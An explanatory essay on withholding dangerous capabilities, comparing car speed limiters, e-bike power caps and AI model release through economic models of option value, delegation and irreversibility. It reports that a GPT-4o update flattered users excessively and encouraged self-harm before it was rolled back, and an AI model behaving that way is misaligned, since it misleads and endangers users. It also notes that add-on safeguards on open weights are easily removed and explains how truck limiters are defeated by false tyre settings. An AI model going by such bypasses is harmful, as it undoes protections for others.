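# Keeping a capability in case it is needed, or leaving it out on purpose: speed limiters, e-bike power caps and AI models

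## What does it mean to keep or withhold a capability?

A capability is something a product can do, whether or not anyone ever makes it do so. A car that can reach 250 km/h has that capability while parked, and an AI model that can find security flaws in software has it even when nobody is asking about software. The maker of a product with a dangerous capability can sell it as it is or withhold the capability, which means deliberately not giving users a capability that the maker has or could build. Carmakers fit devices that hold a car below a chosen speed. Regulators limit the power of electric bicycles, and bicycle makers build to the limit. AI developers have kept some of their models' skills, and a few whole models, from the public.

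People who object to speed limiters usually cite emergencies. In Streetsblog's *Six Arguments Against 'Speed Limiting' Technology*, the mobility researcher David Zipper responds to the examples drivers raise: rushing a woman in labour to hospital, passing a slow vehicle on a two-lane road, and escaping a dangerous pursuer whose car has no limiter. Volvo Cars allows for similar situations. Its *Speed limiter* page for owners explains how to override the limit when the driver needs to "accelerate the car out of a situation quickly".

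In *Comment on WeRide*, an online forum thread, one e-bike rider wants a stronger motor for cargo bikes so that a family can carry children and their sports gear without owning a car, and another points out that easier climbing is one of the main reasons to buy an e-bike. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the skills that make an AI model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws in important software". A security team that cannot use such a model has to look for the flaws without it.

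Without the details, the argument runs like this:

1. Somebody may one day need the capability.
2. As long as nobody uses it, it does no harm.
3. So the product should keep it.

The argument is appealing partly because it needs no numbers. If keeping the capability really has no downside, then any chance of needing it is reason enough to keep it, even one in a million. Zipper responds to the hospital story by asking how often that happens, and then what ambulances are for. Both questions are sensible, but they only concern how rarely the capability is needed, which doesn't matter if keeping it has no downside.

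The first premise is hard to deny, because for almost any capability someone can describe a day on which it would save a life. The argument therefore depends on the second premise. Read strictly, that premise is close to a tautology, since a top speed that no driver uses hurts no one, but it doesn't describe the maker's choice. The maker is choosing whether to make the capability available to someone, and nobody can promise on the day of sale that it will stay unused until an emergency.

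The argument also has no upper limit, because whatever justifies a car that can do 150 km/h also justifies one that can do 250 km/h. Zipper says he is baffled that so many cars can reach 155 miles per hour (about 250 km/h) when the highest US speed limit, on one stretch of Texas highway, is 85 miles per hour (about 137 km/h).

A more careful version of the second premise would be only that the harm from keeping the capability is smaller than the good it may do. That good is called option value, the value of being able to do something later, apart from any use made of it now. Almost all of a kitchen fire extinguisher's value is option value, since its owner hopes never to use it. Option value can be large, and economists have formal ways to estimate it, but comparing it with the harm requires an estimate of the harm too.

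### Leaving it out, locking it, or choosing who gets it

Makers withhold capabilities in quite different ways, and the differences show up when someone tries to get the capability back.

**Omission** means not building the capability into the product. A bicycle maker who fits a small motor has omitted the power of a large one, and the owner would have to buy another motor to get it, because no password or hidden menu can unlock it. A cap is a fixed upper limit on something measurable, such as speed or power. Motors have two power figures, so a cap in watts is ambiguous unless the rule names one of them. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *MTI Electric Bicycle Safety Study Identifies Illegal, Over-Powered Devices as Key Problem* (2025) describes continuous power, also called rated power, as the output a motor can sustain without overheating, and peak power as the most it can generate, which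 it cannot sustain.

An AI model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. Because the model learns these numbers from enormous amounts of text, a developer who wants to leave out a certain kind of knowledge can remove the relevant documents before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological risks.

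A **lock** leaves a capability in the product but blocks its use with software, hardware or a filter. For example, a speed limiter (called a governor in older texts) stops the engine from driving a vehicle faster than a set speed. The engine keeps its full power. Volvo Cars compares its version to cruise control in reverse, in that the driver still works the accelerator but the car will not go past the chosen maximum. Intelligent speed assistance, a newer system, uses the local speed limit and either warns the driver or restricts the car's speed.

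Speed limiters on cars usually have an override that lets the driver exceed the limit for a time in an emergency. The driver overrides Volvo's limiter by flooring the pedal, while the pedal function in Volvo Cars' *Intelligent Speed Assist (ISA)* needs only a firmer press. Zipper describes systems that combine two limits: a soft one at the posted speed, which the driver can suspend briefly with a button, and a hard one at perhaps 90 miles per hour, which can't be suspended. This answers the hospital story well, because the driver keeps some extra speed for an emergency and loses only the speeds that hardly any emergency calls for.

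AI developers lock capabilities with safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that inspect requests or answers and block or redirect the risky ones. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older, less capable model. The user still gets an answer, but from a model less able to give a dangerous one. Fable 5's successor works in much the same way, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

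**Restricted access** keeps a capability from the public but makes it available to chosen users or the maker's own staff. For example, pharmacies stock prescription medicine at full strength, but patients need a doctor's signature to get it. The clearest example in AI is Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had gone only to selected organisations.

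The same model weights can have a capability locked for most customers and available to a few who pass vetting. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) criticize debates about releasing AI for conflating the decision about how capable a system may become with the decision about who may obtain a given capability. Omitting a capability addresses the first decision. Locks and restricted access address the second, since the capability still exists.

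To the user of an e-bike or an AI model, a capability that was left out and one that is locked can seem the same. Suppose two e-bikes both deliver 250 watts, one because its motor can do no more and the other because software limits a motor that could deliver three times as much. They climb the same hill at the same speed until the second bike's owner finds the right setting, or a video explaining how to change it. Under the NSW Government's *E-Bike FAQs*, the guidance for riders in the Australian state of New South Wales, a bike that can exceed the power limit is illegal on public roads even if software keeps it below that limit, so the rule is about what the bike can do rather than what its owner does with it.

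### Who holds the option

Whether a spare capability stays harmless until somebody needs it depends on who holds it, whether the maker can reverse the decision to include it, and whether the holder suffers when things go wrong.

The holder of a capability may be the user, the maker or an outsider, meaning someone the maker never meant to have it. A carmaker sells speed to everyone who buys the car, including people who will use it on an empty road at night for no reason. The stories people tell are about holders in need, such as a driver with a passenger in labour or an engineer racing to close a security hole in a hospital's network.

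This point applies more strongly when a capability is dual use, meaning it is useful for both protection and attack. A request to find the weak spot in a program looks much the same whether the person plans to repair it or break in. Anthropic gives this as a reason for broad classifiers, since queries that help security professionals and biology researchers could be dangerous if malicious actors could make them too.

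If somebody may need a capability, that is therefore a reason to give it to that person, but not enough reason to give it to everybody. Society already makes this distinction for speed. Ambulances, in effect, restrict fast driving to trained drivers with a siren and an employer who is responsible for both. This kind of restriction works only if the maker, or someone else, can tell who needs the capability. A company can check a security team's credentials, but a car dealer can't tell which customers will one day have to outrun a forest fire.

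The form of withholding also affects who can still use the capability. If it is locked, the maker can usually unlock it, and so can anyone who learns to bypass the lock; the NSW Government describes owners who change their e-bikes' hardware or software to get past the limits. If access is restricted, the maker and approved users can use it. Omission comes closest to making the capability unavailable to everyone, although the maker can add it to the next version and a determined owner can rebuild the product.

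### Whether anyone can take it back

A maker who withholds a capability can usually release it later. The reverse is often much harder.

E-bikes are a mild example. New South Wales had raised its power limit to 500 watts, but in *Making e-bikes safer for kids and communities this Christmas*, the NSW Government announced that it would go back to 250. By then people had legally bought the stronger bikes. Owners have until 1 March 2029 to move to a compliant model, after which police can seize bikes that don't meet the standard. The state can still reverse its choice, but doing so means a transition of about three years and a good deal of ill feeling.

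With AI, the answer depends almost entirely on where the weights are stored. If they stay on the developer's computers and customers use the model over the internet, the developer can change or withdraw it. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Anthropic likewise suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it.

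Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot switch off every copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that "open-weight releases are irreversible". Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released with open weights and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering gpt-oss-120b, every existing copy would still work.

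A developer that releases a model's weights loses more than the ability to recall it. Toh and Jain note that the developer of a hosted model can monitor use, slow down heavy users, cut off abusers, investigate, update the safeguards and shut the model down. None of this is possible with a downloaded copy. Safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate programs running alongside the model, are also lost. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass such add-on safeguards. Nor can the developer restrict access once the weights are public. Omission is therefore the only form of withholding with much chance of surviving an open release, and how well it survives is a complicated technical question.

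Withholding a capability is not always the cautious choice, because the maker may be able to reverse the decision but not all of its consequences. If a driver needed another 30 km/h to get clear of something, a later software update would not help. If attackers empty a bank's systems while its security team waits for approval, later approval does not bring the money back. Still, a refusal fails one case at a time, so the maker can learn from each failure and relent. If an open release turns out badly, the maker can apply the lesson to the next model but can do nothing about the one already released.

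### Whether the holder bears the harm

If a capability could hurt only the person who has it, there is a decent case for letting that person decide whether to keep it, since the same person gets the benefit and suffers the harm. A very sharp kitchen knife is roughly like this for a careful cook who lives alone. Most of the capabilities that people argue about also put others at risk. A driver who speeds endangers himself, but also people who never agreed to the risk and get nothing from it. When drivers appeal to their freedom, Zipper points to a crash at a Los Angeles crossing in which a driver going at nearly 100 miles per hour killed six people, and says the victims' freedom was not respected.

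This skews even an honest holder's judgment. Someone who keeps all the benefit of an option and bears a tenth of its harm will think it worth keeping long after its total harm exceeds its benefit. An attacker with a capable AI model is close to the extreme case, because the victims bear the damage and the attacker bears none of it unless the police catch them.

People who argue against spare capabilities tend to forget that the benefits can also go to people other than the user. When a volunteer who maintains widely used software finds a flaw in it with an AI model and repairs it, nearly all the benefit goes to strangers who run the software and will never hear about the flaw. The volunteer may not think the model is worth paying for or applying for, even though it would be worth a great deal to those strangers.

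## When is an unused option worth keeping, and when is it better removed?

A free spare capability cannot leave someone worse off if she acts alone, knows what she wants, and always picks the best action open to her. If the added action is better than all her others, she gains by taking it, and if not, she carries on as before. Her result is the maximum of u(a) over the set of available actions A, where u(a) is the value of action a to her, and making a set bigger cannot lower its maximum. *Harmful Options*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that a rational agent can ignore an offer that is worse than the current choice.

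An extra action can be worth having even if she doesn't yet know what it is for. People value money partly because they don't yet know what they will want to buy, and Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, argues that choice is valuable in the same way. People's preferences change more than they expect, so they have reason to keep options they can't yet see a use for. But Schmidt doesn't think all options are equally valuable. A fiftieth brand of bottled water adds almost nothing, while being able to afford a car opens up many other things to do. The last 100 km/h of a car's top speed adds little to what anyone can do, though me-too buyers see it as adding a lot.

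The proof about the lone chooser assumes that keeping the option takes no resources, that nobody else can use it or suffer if she uses it badly, that she will want the same things when the moment comes as she does now, and that other people behave as they would if she didn't have it. Most of these assumptions are false for a car that can do 250 km/h or an AI model that can break into computers.

### How a free option can do harm

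In *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued against John Rawls's view that each person should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. Most people don't want that much liberty, since they would rather that nobody, themselves included, had the right to pollute. Green (2012) describes the exchange in *Dworkin on choice*. Rawls answered that people need not use a liberty they don't want. Dworkin replied that everyone else gets the liberty too, so a person can reasonably object to it even if they never use it.

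The reply applies to cars. A driver who never goes above 110 km/h loses nothing by owning a car that can do 250, but she may lose a good deal if everyone around her owns one. Schmidt wants people to have far more choice than they have now, but accepts that harm to others can outweigh the value of an option.

An option can also harm its holder because of how other people respond to it. Some shops put up a notice that the clerk cannot open the safe. Being able to open it would not raise the clerk's pay, but it would give a robber a reason to threaten him. A driver whose van cannot exceed 100 km/h can tell a boss who wants the parcels sooner that the van won't go any faster. If one e-bike maker sells a much stronger motor for steep hills, rivals may match it to keep their customers, and pedestrians then meet faster bikes from the other brands too.

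Self-control is an unusual case because the person at risk is also the one choosing. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) described two hotel guests who both expect to want the late film. One makes sure the room has a television, while the other asks for a room without one to avoid watching it. Schelling said he would pay extra to have the television disconnected, explaining that "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences."

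Schelling meant a conflict between two selves in the same person, not ordinary changes of mood. A cyclist who wants a strong motor on the hill and none on the flat has no such conflict, but a driver who is calm when buying a car and furious when stuck behind a tractor may have one. It isn't always obvious which self deserves help. Schelling noticed that he was hardly impartial about people who won't get out of bed, because he wrote only when he was awake. Someone who designs a speed limiter at a desk has a similar bias against the driver in a hurry, who sometimes has a good reason to be.

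Schelling's guest removes the television because he expects to give in. In a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), he might remove it even though he expects to resist, because resisting takes effort. They gave a set of options A the value

U(A) = max [u(a) + v(a)] − max v(b), with a and b both ranging over A,

where u is how good an option is on reflection and v is how tempting it is. Suppose sleep has u = 5 and v = 0, and the film has u = 2 and v = 2. A room without a television is worth 5. In a room with one, sleep still wins by 5 to 4, but the guest has to subtract 2 for the temptation, which leaves 3. He never turns the television on, and it has cost him 2 all the same. So even the premise that an unused capability does no harm, which sounds like a tautology, can be false.

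Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, ran a laboratory experiment designed to separate people who want a restriction because they expect to give in to temptation from people who want one even though they expect to resist. Subjects did a tedious task, with reading a story as the temptation. They first ranked menus with and without access to the story. A random mechanism then determined which menu they got, so some people who had asked not to have the story faced it anyway.

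Finally, a maker that keeps a capability but locks it must maintain the lock, repair it when people find a way around it, deal with customers it has blocked by mistake, and keep thieves out. If this work costs more than the option is worth, the maker should remove the capability, even if nobody ever breaks in.

### Keeping it, removing it or adding an override

When an option can do harm, its value depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it causes. Suppose, for illustration, that among 100,000 users a capability prevents 2 serious injuries a year and causes 10. The maker can keep it, remove it, or put it behind an override that still allows 90% of the rescues and 20% of the misuse.

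| Choice | Injuries prevented | Injuries caused | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Remove | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add an override | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

Removal is slightly better than the override. The override would be better if it let through less than 18% of the misuse, because it still prevents 1.8 injuries, which is 18% of the 10 that misuse causes. More generally, if the capability prevents B injuries and causes H, and the override preserves a share k of the rescues and lets through a share m of the misuse, the override is better than removal when m is below kB/H.

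No study of real users could reliably distinguish 18% from 20%, so a maker with these numbers might as well decide on other grounds, such as convenience. Putting the capability behind an override, instead of leaving it open to everyone at all times, prevents 7.8 injuries a year, and removing it entirely prevents another 0.2.

The ranking changes quickly with the ratio of injuries prevented to injuries caused. If the capability caused 5 injuries instead of 10, the override would score 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8 and beat removal. If it prevented 12 injuries and caused 10, keeping it would score 2, so a maker who compared only keeping and removing would keep it, even though the override would score 10.8 − 2.0 = 8.8.

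B must count only the injuries that nothing else would have prevented. A rescue by fast car doesn't count if an ambulance would have arrived in time anyway. Some people who lose a capability will find another way to do the same damage, so H must leave out that damage too. Speed limiters already have overrides, so researchers can measure k and m, at least for cars.

### Where to put a cap

Speed and power come in degrees, so a maker also has to decide how much to leave in. Economists study this as a problem of delegation, in which a principal sets the rules and lets an agent choose from a permitted set of decisions. The agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different, and the principal can't use payments to align their interests. A driver, for example, can see the road when the regulator can't, but wants to go a little faster than is best for everyone.

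Bengt Holmström analysed the problem in 1977. As *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) restates his result, the principal does best by letting the agent choose freely up to a cap when three conditions hold: all situations within a range are equally likely, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the right decision, and the agent's bias is the same in every situation.

Ball and Gao also give an equation for the cap. Let θ be the right speed for the conditions, b the driver's bias, and t the value of θ at which the cap begins to bind. Then

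t + b = E[θ | θ ≥ t].

The left side is the cap, which is the speed a driver wants when the right speed is t. The right side is the average right speed in all the situations where the cap limits the driver's speed. Suppose the right speed is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 130 km/h and drivers always want to go 10 km/h faster than the right speed. Then t + 10 = (t + 130)/2, so t is 110 km/h and the cap is 120 km/h.

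This cap of 120 km/h is lower than 130, the highest speed that is right for any driver. Raising it to 130 would help the drivers who should go at 130, but it would also let those who should go at 112 drive at the 122 they want. A cap of 120 balances the error of holding some drivers back against the error of letting others go too fast. The best cap falls as drivers become more biased, to 110 with a bias of 20 km/h and 105 with a bias of 25. At 105, which is the average right speed, the cap limits every driver. A cap is therefore not necessarily too low just because someone needs more than it allows.

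The result's conditions fit emergencies poorly. With squared losses, being 10 km/h too slow is exactly as bad as being 10 km/h too fast, which is unrealistic for a driver escaping a wildfire. Later economists relaxed some of the conditions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) found that a single unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. With a constant bias b, Ball and Gao's version requires that the probability density of θ never fall proportionally faster than 1/b. For a bias of 10 km/h, the density can fall by no more than about 10% for each extra km/h.

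If high needs become rare faster than that, a gap may work better than a plain cap. A car that could do 110 or 140 but nothing between would be of little use to a driver who wanted 115, since 140 is much faster than he wants. It would still serve someone who needed the speed. I know of no carmaker that sells such a car, but an override that opens a separate emergency mode has some of the same effect.

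Ball and Gao add the case of agents who must first make an effort to learn about their situation. An agent with no room to act has little reason to investigate, so a tight limit can leave decisions less well informed. Withholding a capability can therefore give a security team less reason to look into a suspicious program, a drawback that doesn't show up in a count of blocked requests.

### Commitment against flexibility

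In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) applied similar mathematics to a person who limits her own later choices. She will have to divide a fixed sum between immediate spending and saving. Beforehand, she values the outcome at θU(c) + W(k), where c is immediate spending, k is saving, and θ is how urgently she will need money when she chooses. When she chooses, she values it at θU(c) + βW(k), with β at most 1. A lower β means a stronger temptation to spend. Only she observes θ, and not until she chooses.

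Full flexibility is best if she faces no temptation (β = 1), and fixing everything in advance is best if she is tempted but will learn nothing new. When she is tempted and will also learn something new, Amador and colleagues found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, which is the same as a cap on spending, provided that the urgency of the need has an upper limit. Their explanation is that a tempted person with need θ behaves like an untempted person with need θ/β. If β is 0.8 and the greatest possible need is 100, anyone whose true need is above 80 will behave as if it were above 100, which no real need could justify, so flexibility has no benefit in that range.

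A minimum with free choice above it is the best rule only if a further condition holds, which Amador and colleagues call Assumption A. F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ), where F is the distribution of needs and f its density, must not decrease as θ rises to the point where the minimum starts to bind. Roughly, this means the density must not drop too steeply. The condition is easier to meet when the temptation is weaker. When it fails, the person can do better by also removing some options in the middle, for much the same reason as in the example of the car with a gap between 110 and 140.

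Amador and colleagues point out that the analysis applies to people who harm each other as well as to people with weak self-control. A driver who gives too little weight to other people's safety is like a saver who gives too little weight to her own future.

The case for a cap can depend on whether needs have an upper limit. Amador and colleagues also consider a Pareto distribution, in which extreme needs are rare but have no ceiling. If its tail is heavy enough (an exponent below 1/(1 − β), which is 5 when β is 0.8), it is best to have no cap. Someone who defends a capability by imagining ever more extreme emergencies is in effect claiming that needs are distributed like this. That claim is hard to believe for speed, since bends, tyres and traffic limit how much speed can help anyone. It is harder to dismiss for finding software flaws, since one flaw may expose millions of machines.

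In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of Amador and colleagues' results. Amador and colleagues had concluded that when there are only two possible levels of need, the best arrangement never wastes money on purpose. Ambrus and Egorov showed that it can, and that the waste can fall on the people with the greatest need, even when need varies continuously. Deliberate waste can be useful because it can separate people by how much they need an option. For example, an override that makes the driver stop and fill in a form wastes the time of everyone who uses it, but someone in a real emergency will put up with more of that than someone who is merely impatient.

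### Letting people past the cap

Form-filling is a crude way to tell need from impatience, and a principal who can check the facts can do better. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds an audit to the delegation problem. The principal can pay a fee to learn exactly how great the agent's need is. If the fee is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely up to the threshold, but if that limit is constraining enough, the agent can ask for an audit and get the decision that is right for the verified need.

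Governments use rules like this for their budgets. Since 2010, Germany's limit on borrowing has had an exception for natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Parliament must approve any use of the exception, along with a plan for repaying the extra borrowing.

In Halac and Yared's model, auditing everyone is never optimal, however little an audit costs. When audits cost more, the threshold with an escape clause may not be optimal either, and the principal may prefer to audit only people with middling needs and let those with higher needs overspend unchecked. This requires her to stick to decisions that look wasteful once the audit is over. If she can't commit to them, the threshold with an escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile at all.

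By this standard, most overrides in cars are not escape clauses, because pressing the pedal to the floor shows only that the driver wants to go faster. Vetted access to an AI model comes closer, because the developer can check who the applicant is and what the work involves. But in the escape-clause model the audit comes before the decision, and in an emergency there may be no time for it. An override that works immediately and leaves a record, with penalties for people who use it without good reason, would save that time but give up some certainty that each use is justified. It works only if users expect someone to read the record and can't do irreparable damage first.

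### When waiting has a value of its own

A maker rarely has to decide permanently at the start. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Claude Henry, 1974) analyse the value of waiting when one of the choices is irreversible. A planner who leaves a wild valley undeveloped this year can still build there next year, when she knows more about what the valley is worth, but if she builds now, she cannot undo it. If she considers only the average of the possible outcomes and ignores what she will learn later, she will build too readily.

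Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of keeping a choice open when more information is expected. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it exists even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes.

Suppose a developer can release a capability now or in a year, and release is irreversible, as it is with an open-weight model. Releasing now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 0.7 probability that the capability proves safe and brings a further benefit of 20, and a 0.3 probability that it proves harmful and causes harm of 50. If the developer waits a year, it learns whether the capability is safe and can release it only if it is.

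- Release now: 10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50 = 9
- Wait, learn, then decide: 0.7 × 20 = 14

Waiting is the better choice even though it gives up the first year's income. A developer who ignored what she would learn by waiting would value a release next year at 14 − 15 = −1 and conclude that she would never release. She would therefore put the value of waiting at 0 and release now for 9. The quasi-option value is 14, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it.

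Option value can therefore favour withholding as well as shipping, because an open release destroys the option to release later.

Suppose the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it once harm appears, after damage of x. Releasing now is worth 24 − 0.3x, which is better than waiting if x is below about 33. If tests during the year catch only a share d of harmful capabilities, and never flag a safe one as harmful, waiting is worth 14 − 15(1 − d) and is better than the irreversible release only if d is above two thirds. If the developer can learn nothing without releasing, a year's delay only costs money. Restricted access is attractive partly because the developer can learn from it before taking an irreversible step.

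The reversible case assumes that a developer who can withdraw a product will do so. People make a similar assumption when they defend a programme of doubtful value by saying it would be easier to stop later than to restart. The objection is that a programme can be very hard to stop once people earn their living from it, especially if only they can judge it. A capability on sale also acquires defenders, because customers build their work around it and a sales team has targets that depend on it.

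To add this objection to the example, suppose withdrawal would limit the damage to 20, but the developer follows through only with probability s, and otherwise the full damage of 50 occurs. Releasing now then has an expected value of 9 + 9s, which beats waiting only if s is above 5/9, or about 56%. Inertia can also prolong waiting. A one-year pause may last five years because nobody wants to be the person who ends it.

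### What rivals do to the value of waiting

Unlike the planner in the valley, a developer of AI models has competitors, and one of them may release the same capability during the year. If the capability is harmful, let r be the probability that a rival causes the same harm while the developer waits. Releasing now is still worth 9, since the harm happens only once. Waiting is worth 14 − 15r, so it is better only when r is below 1/3.

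That still overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes the rival takes none of the developer's later income. If a rival's release would also cost the developer half of the later 20, waiting would pay 14 − 22r and the limit would fall to about 23%. It may not matter to society which company earns the money, so a developer can gain from hurrying even when society does not. The value of waiting also depends on how far behind the rivals are, since a lead of a few days leaves no time to learn anything.

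Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, takes the effect of rivals to its limit. Tan models the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks, as a contest between two equally capable players. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The payoffs are

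- first player: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second player: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels when the player compares the two. A player prefers to go first once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where both players race to deploy even though each expects to lose by it. For example, if I = 10, D = 1,000, π = 0.8 and S = 0, each player prefers to go first once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 262.5.

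The cancellation requires that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once and with the same risk. In the release example, this is the case r = 1. Release is then worth exactly 10 more than waiting, which is the first year's income, whether the possible harm is 50 or 5,000. For any r below 1, the size of the harm matters quite strongly. If the harm is 500 instead of 50, waiting is better as long as r is below about 93%. Tan's conclusion that the scale of the catastrophe cannot deter anyone therefore holds for players who are certain that their rival will go ahead, but it weakens quickly as they become less certain. Reliable ways to check on a rival's progress would therefore help, though Tan warns that they could also set off a sprint if they revealed that the rival had almost finished.

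Confidence in one's own safety makes the race worse. If a player thinks its system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it gains an extra D(π_self − π_rival) by going first, and this gain grows with the size of the catastrophe. In the illustration, a player that estimates its own chance of being safe at 0.85 and its rival's at 0.80 gains an extra 50 by going first. That is five times the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a worthless system.

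Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to split the prize equally regardless of who deploys first, so that nobody gains by hurrying. The other is to make the first player privately liable for part of the damage. Tan's formula for the liability needed gives zero when the winner takes everything, which cannot be right because the race is fiercest in that case. Setting the two thresholds equal gives a liability as large as D when S = 0. No company could pay for a global catastrophe afterwards, so liability on that scale would have to work through insurance or money set aside in advance, and even then it would cover only a fraction of the damage.

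## How often is the spare capability needed in an emergency?

People who want speed in reserve claim that drivers avoid some crashes by accelerating. Truck drivers have argued this in the most detail, because limiters have been compulsory on heavy trucks in Australia and Europe since the 1990s and in Ontario and Quebec since 2009.

Gene Michaud, a truck driver in Ontario, got a ticket in 2009 for having his speed limiter set at 109.4 km/h instead of the legal 105, and fought it in court. According to Today's Trucking's *Court Upholds Ontario Truck Speed Limiter Law*, he argued that a limited truck could not accelerate at exits and ramps, where vehicles travel at very different speeds. He also said it could not pass slower vehicles quickly, or pull itself straight when the trailer starts to swing in a jack-knife.

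Extra speed makes a serious difference to overtaking on a two-lane road. A truck has to gain roughly 60 metres on another truck to pass it. If the truck ahead is doing 100 km/h, passing it takes 43 seconds and nearly 1.3 km of road at 105 km/h, and 14 seconds and less than half a kilometre at 115 km/h. But a driver who knows what the truck can do can choose not to overtake, so the case for reserve speed is limited to overtakes that go wrong halfway, when the driver can no longer brake and drop back.

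Another complaint is that a slow truck is a hazard because faster traffic runs into the back of it. This claim is easier to check because it applies to all driving, not just emergencies. Claims about escaping danger are the hardest to check because nobody seems to count the drivers who outran a wildfire or a pursuer. In a large evacuation, the usual obstacle is a traffic jam.

### Accelerating out of trouble

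There is little data on how often drivers avoid a crash by accelerating. *Description of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios* (Najm, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2013) analysed police-reported US crashes from 2004 to 2008 that involved cars and other light vehicles. In the 17 types of collision studied, 58% of the drivers made no recorded attempt to avoid the crash. About 17% braked, 20% steered and 3% did both. Fewer than 2% tried anything else, including accelerating.

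These data cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who avoided one by accelerating, and there could be many of them. But most drivers who accelerate out of trouble don't need a high top speed. Najm and colleagues found that a very large share of collisions between crossing vehicles happened where the limit was 35 miles per hour (56 km/h) or less. A limiter set at 105 km/h wouldn't affect someone who speeds up from 40 to 60 km/h to clear a junction, though a system that holds the car to the local limit could.

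Records of near misses would be better evidence, and Michaud's case included one such figure. Double Aspect's *Safety, First* (2015), a post on a Canadian law blog, quotes the appeal court's account of a study in which drivers used acceleration in fewer than 2% of traffic conflicts. The court treated this as the share of conflicts in which acceleration was *needed*. Double Aspect objects that drivers who accelerated may have had other ways out, and that nobody knew how fast the vehicles were going. Both objections suggest that 2% overestimates how often a limiter at 105 km/h would matter. Still, traffic conflicts are common, so even a small share of them could involve many people.

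Braking also changes a vehicle's speed much faster than accelerating does. In the US crash-recorder data, drivers who began to brake two to three seconds before impact averaged more than 0.6 g of braking in two types of rear-end crash. That cuts speed by about 21 km/h every second, and a loaded truck on a motorway gains speed far more slowly. Many drivers react too late. When the vehicle in front was slowing down, 56% of the drivers behind had not braked by one second before impact.

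Michaud did persuade the court that the limiter law would leave some drivers worse off. In *R. v. Michaud (G.)* (2015), the Ontario Court of Appeal held that the law infringed his right to security of the person because it kept him from accelerating past 105 km/h even where he needed to, but the court upheld the law anyway. York University's *A Reluctant Justification* (2015) explains that under Canadian precedent, danger to a single person was enough to establish the infringement, and only then could the court weigh it against the benefit to everyone else. At that stage, the court found that 2% of conflicts did not outweigh the lives that slower trucks would save.

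### What happened when trucks got limiters

The speed limiter on a modern truck is mostly a setting in the engine's computer. In *Speed Limiters*, Clarke (2007) answered the Canadian government's questions on behalf of North American truck makers. A sensor measures how fast the transmission's output shaft turns, and the computer converts this to road speed using the axle ratio and the rolling radius of the tyres. The computer restricts the fuel when the truck reaches the set speed. Clarke wrote that no truck limiter let the driver temporarily exceed the setting on level ground. A truck can still roll faster downhill until the driver brakes.

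Because the computer calculates speed using the tyre size, an owner can defeat the limiter without changing the speed setting. If the tyres have a radius of 50 cm and someone enters 45, the computer will read 105 km/h when the truck is doing about 117. An inspector who checks only the speed setting will find that setting legal. In 2007 the software for changing these settings cost about $450 and the hardware up to $700. A password protects the settings, but the owner has it and has legitimate reasons to use it, such as fitting different tyres. Clarke thought a fully tamper-proof limiter highly unlikely.

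The National Academies' *Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* describes a survey of how limiters worked in practice. The US Transportation Research Board emailed about 1,500 people, mostly fleet safety managers, but only 103 (about 7%) replied. Typical settings were 65 to 69 miles per hour (105 to 111 km/h). Almost 96% of respondents said limiters did not harm safety or productivity, but 88% thought drivers were probably speeding on slower roads to make up time.

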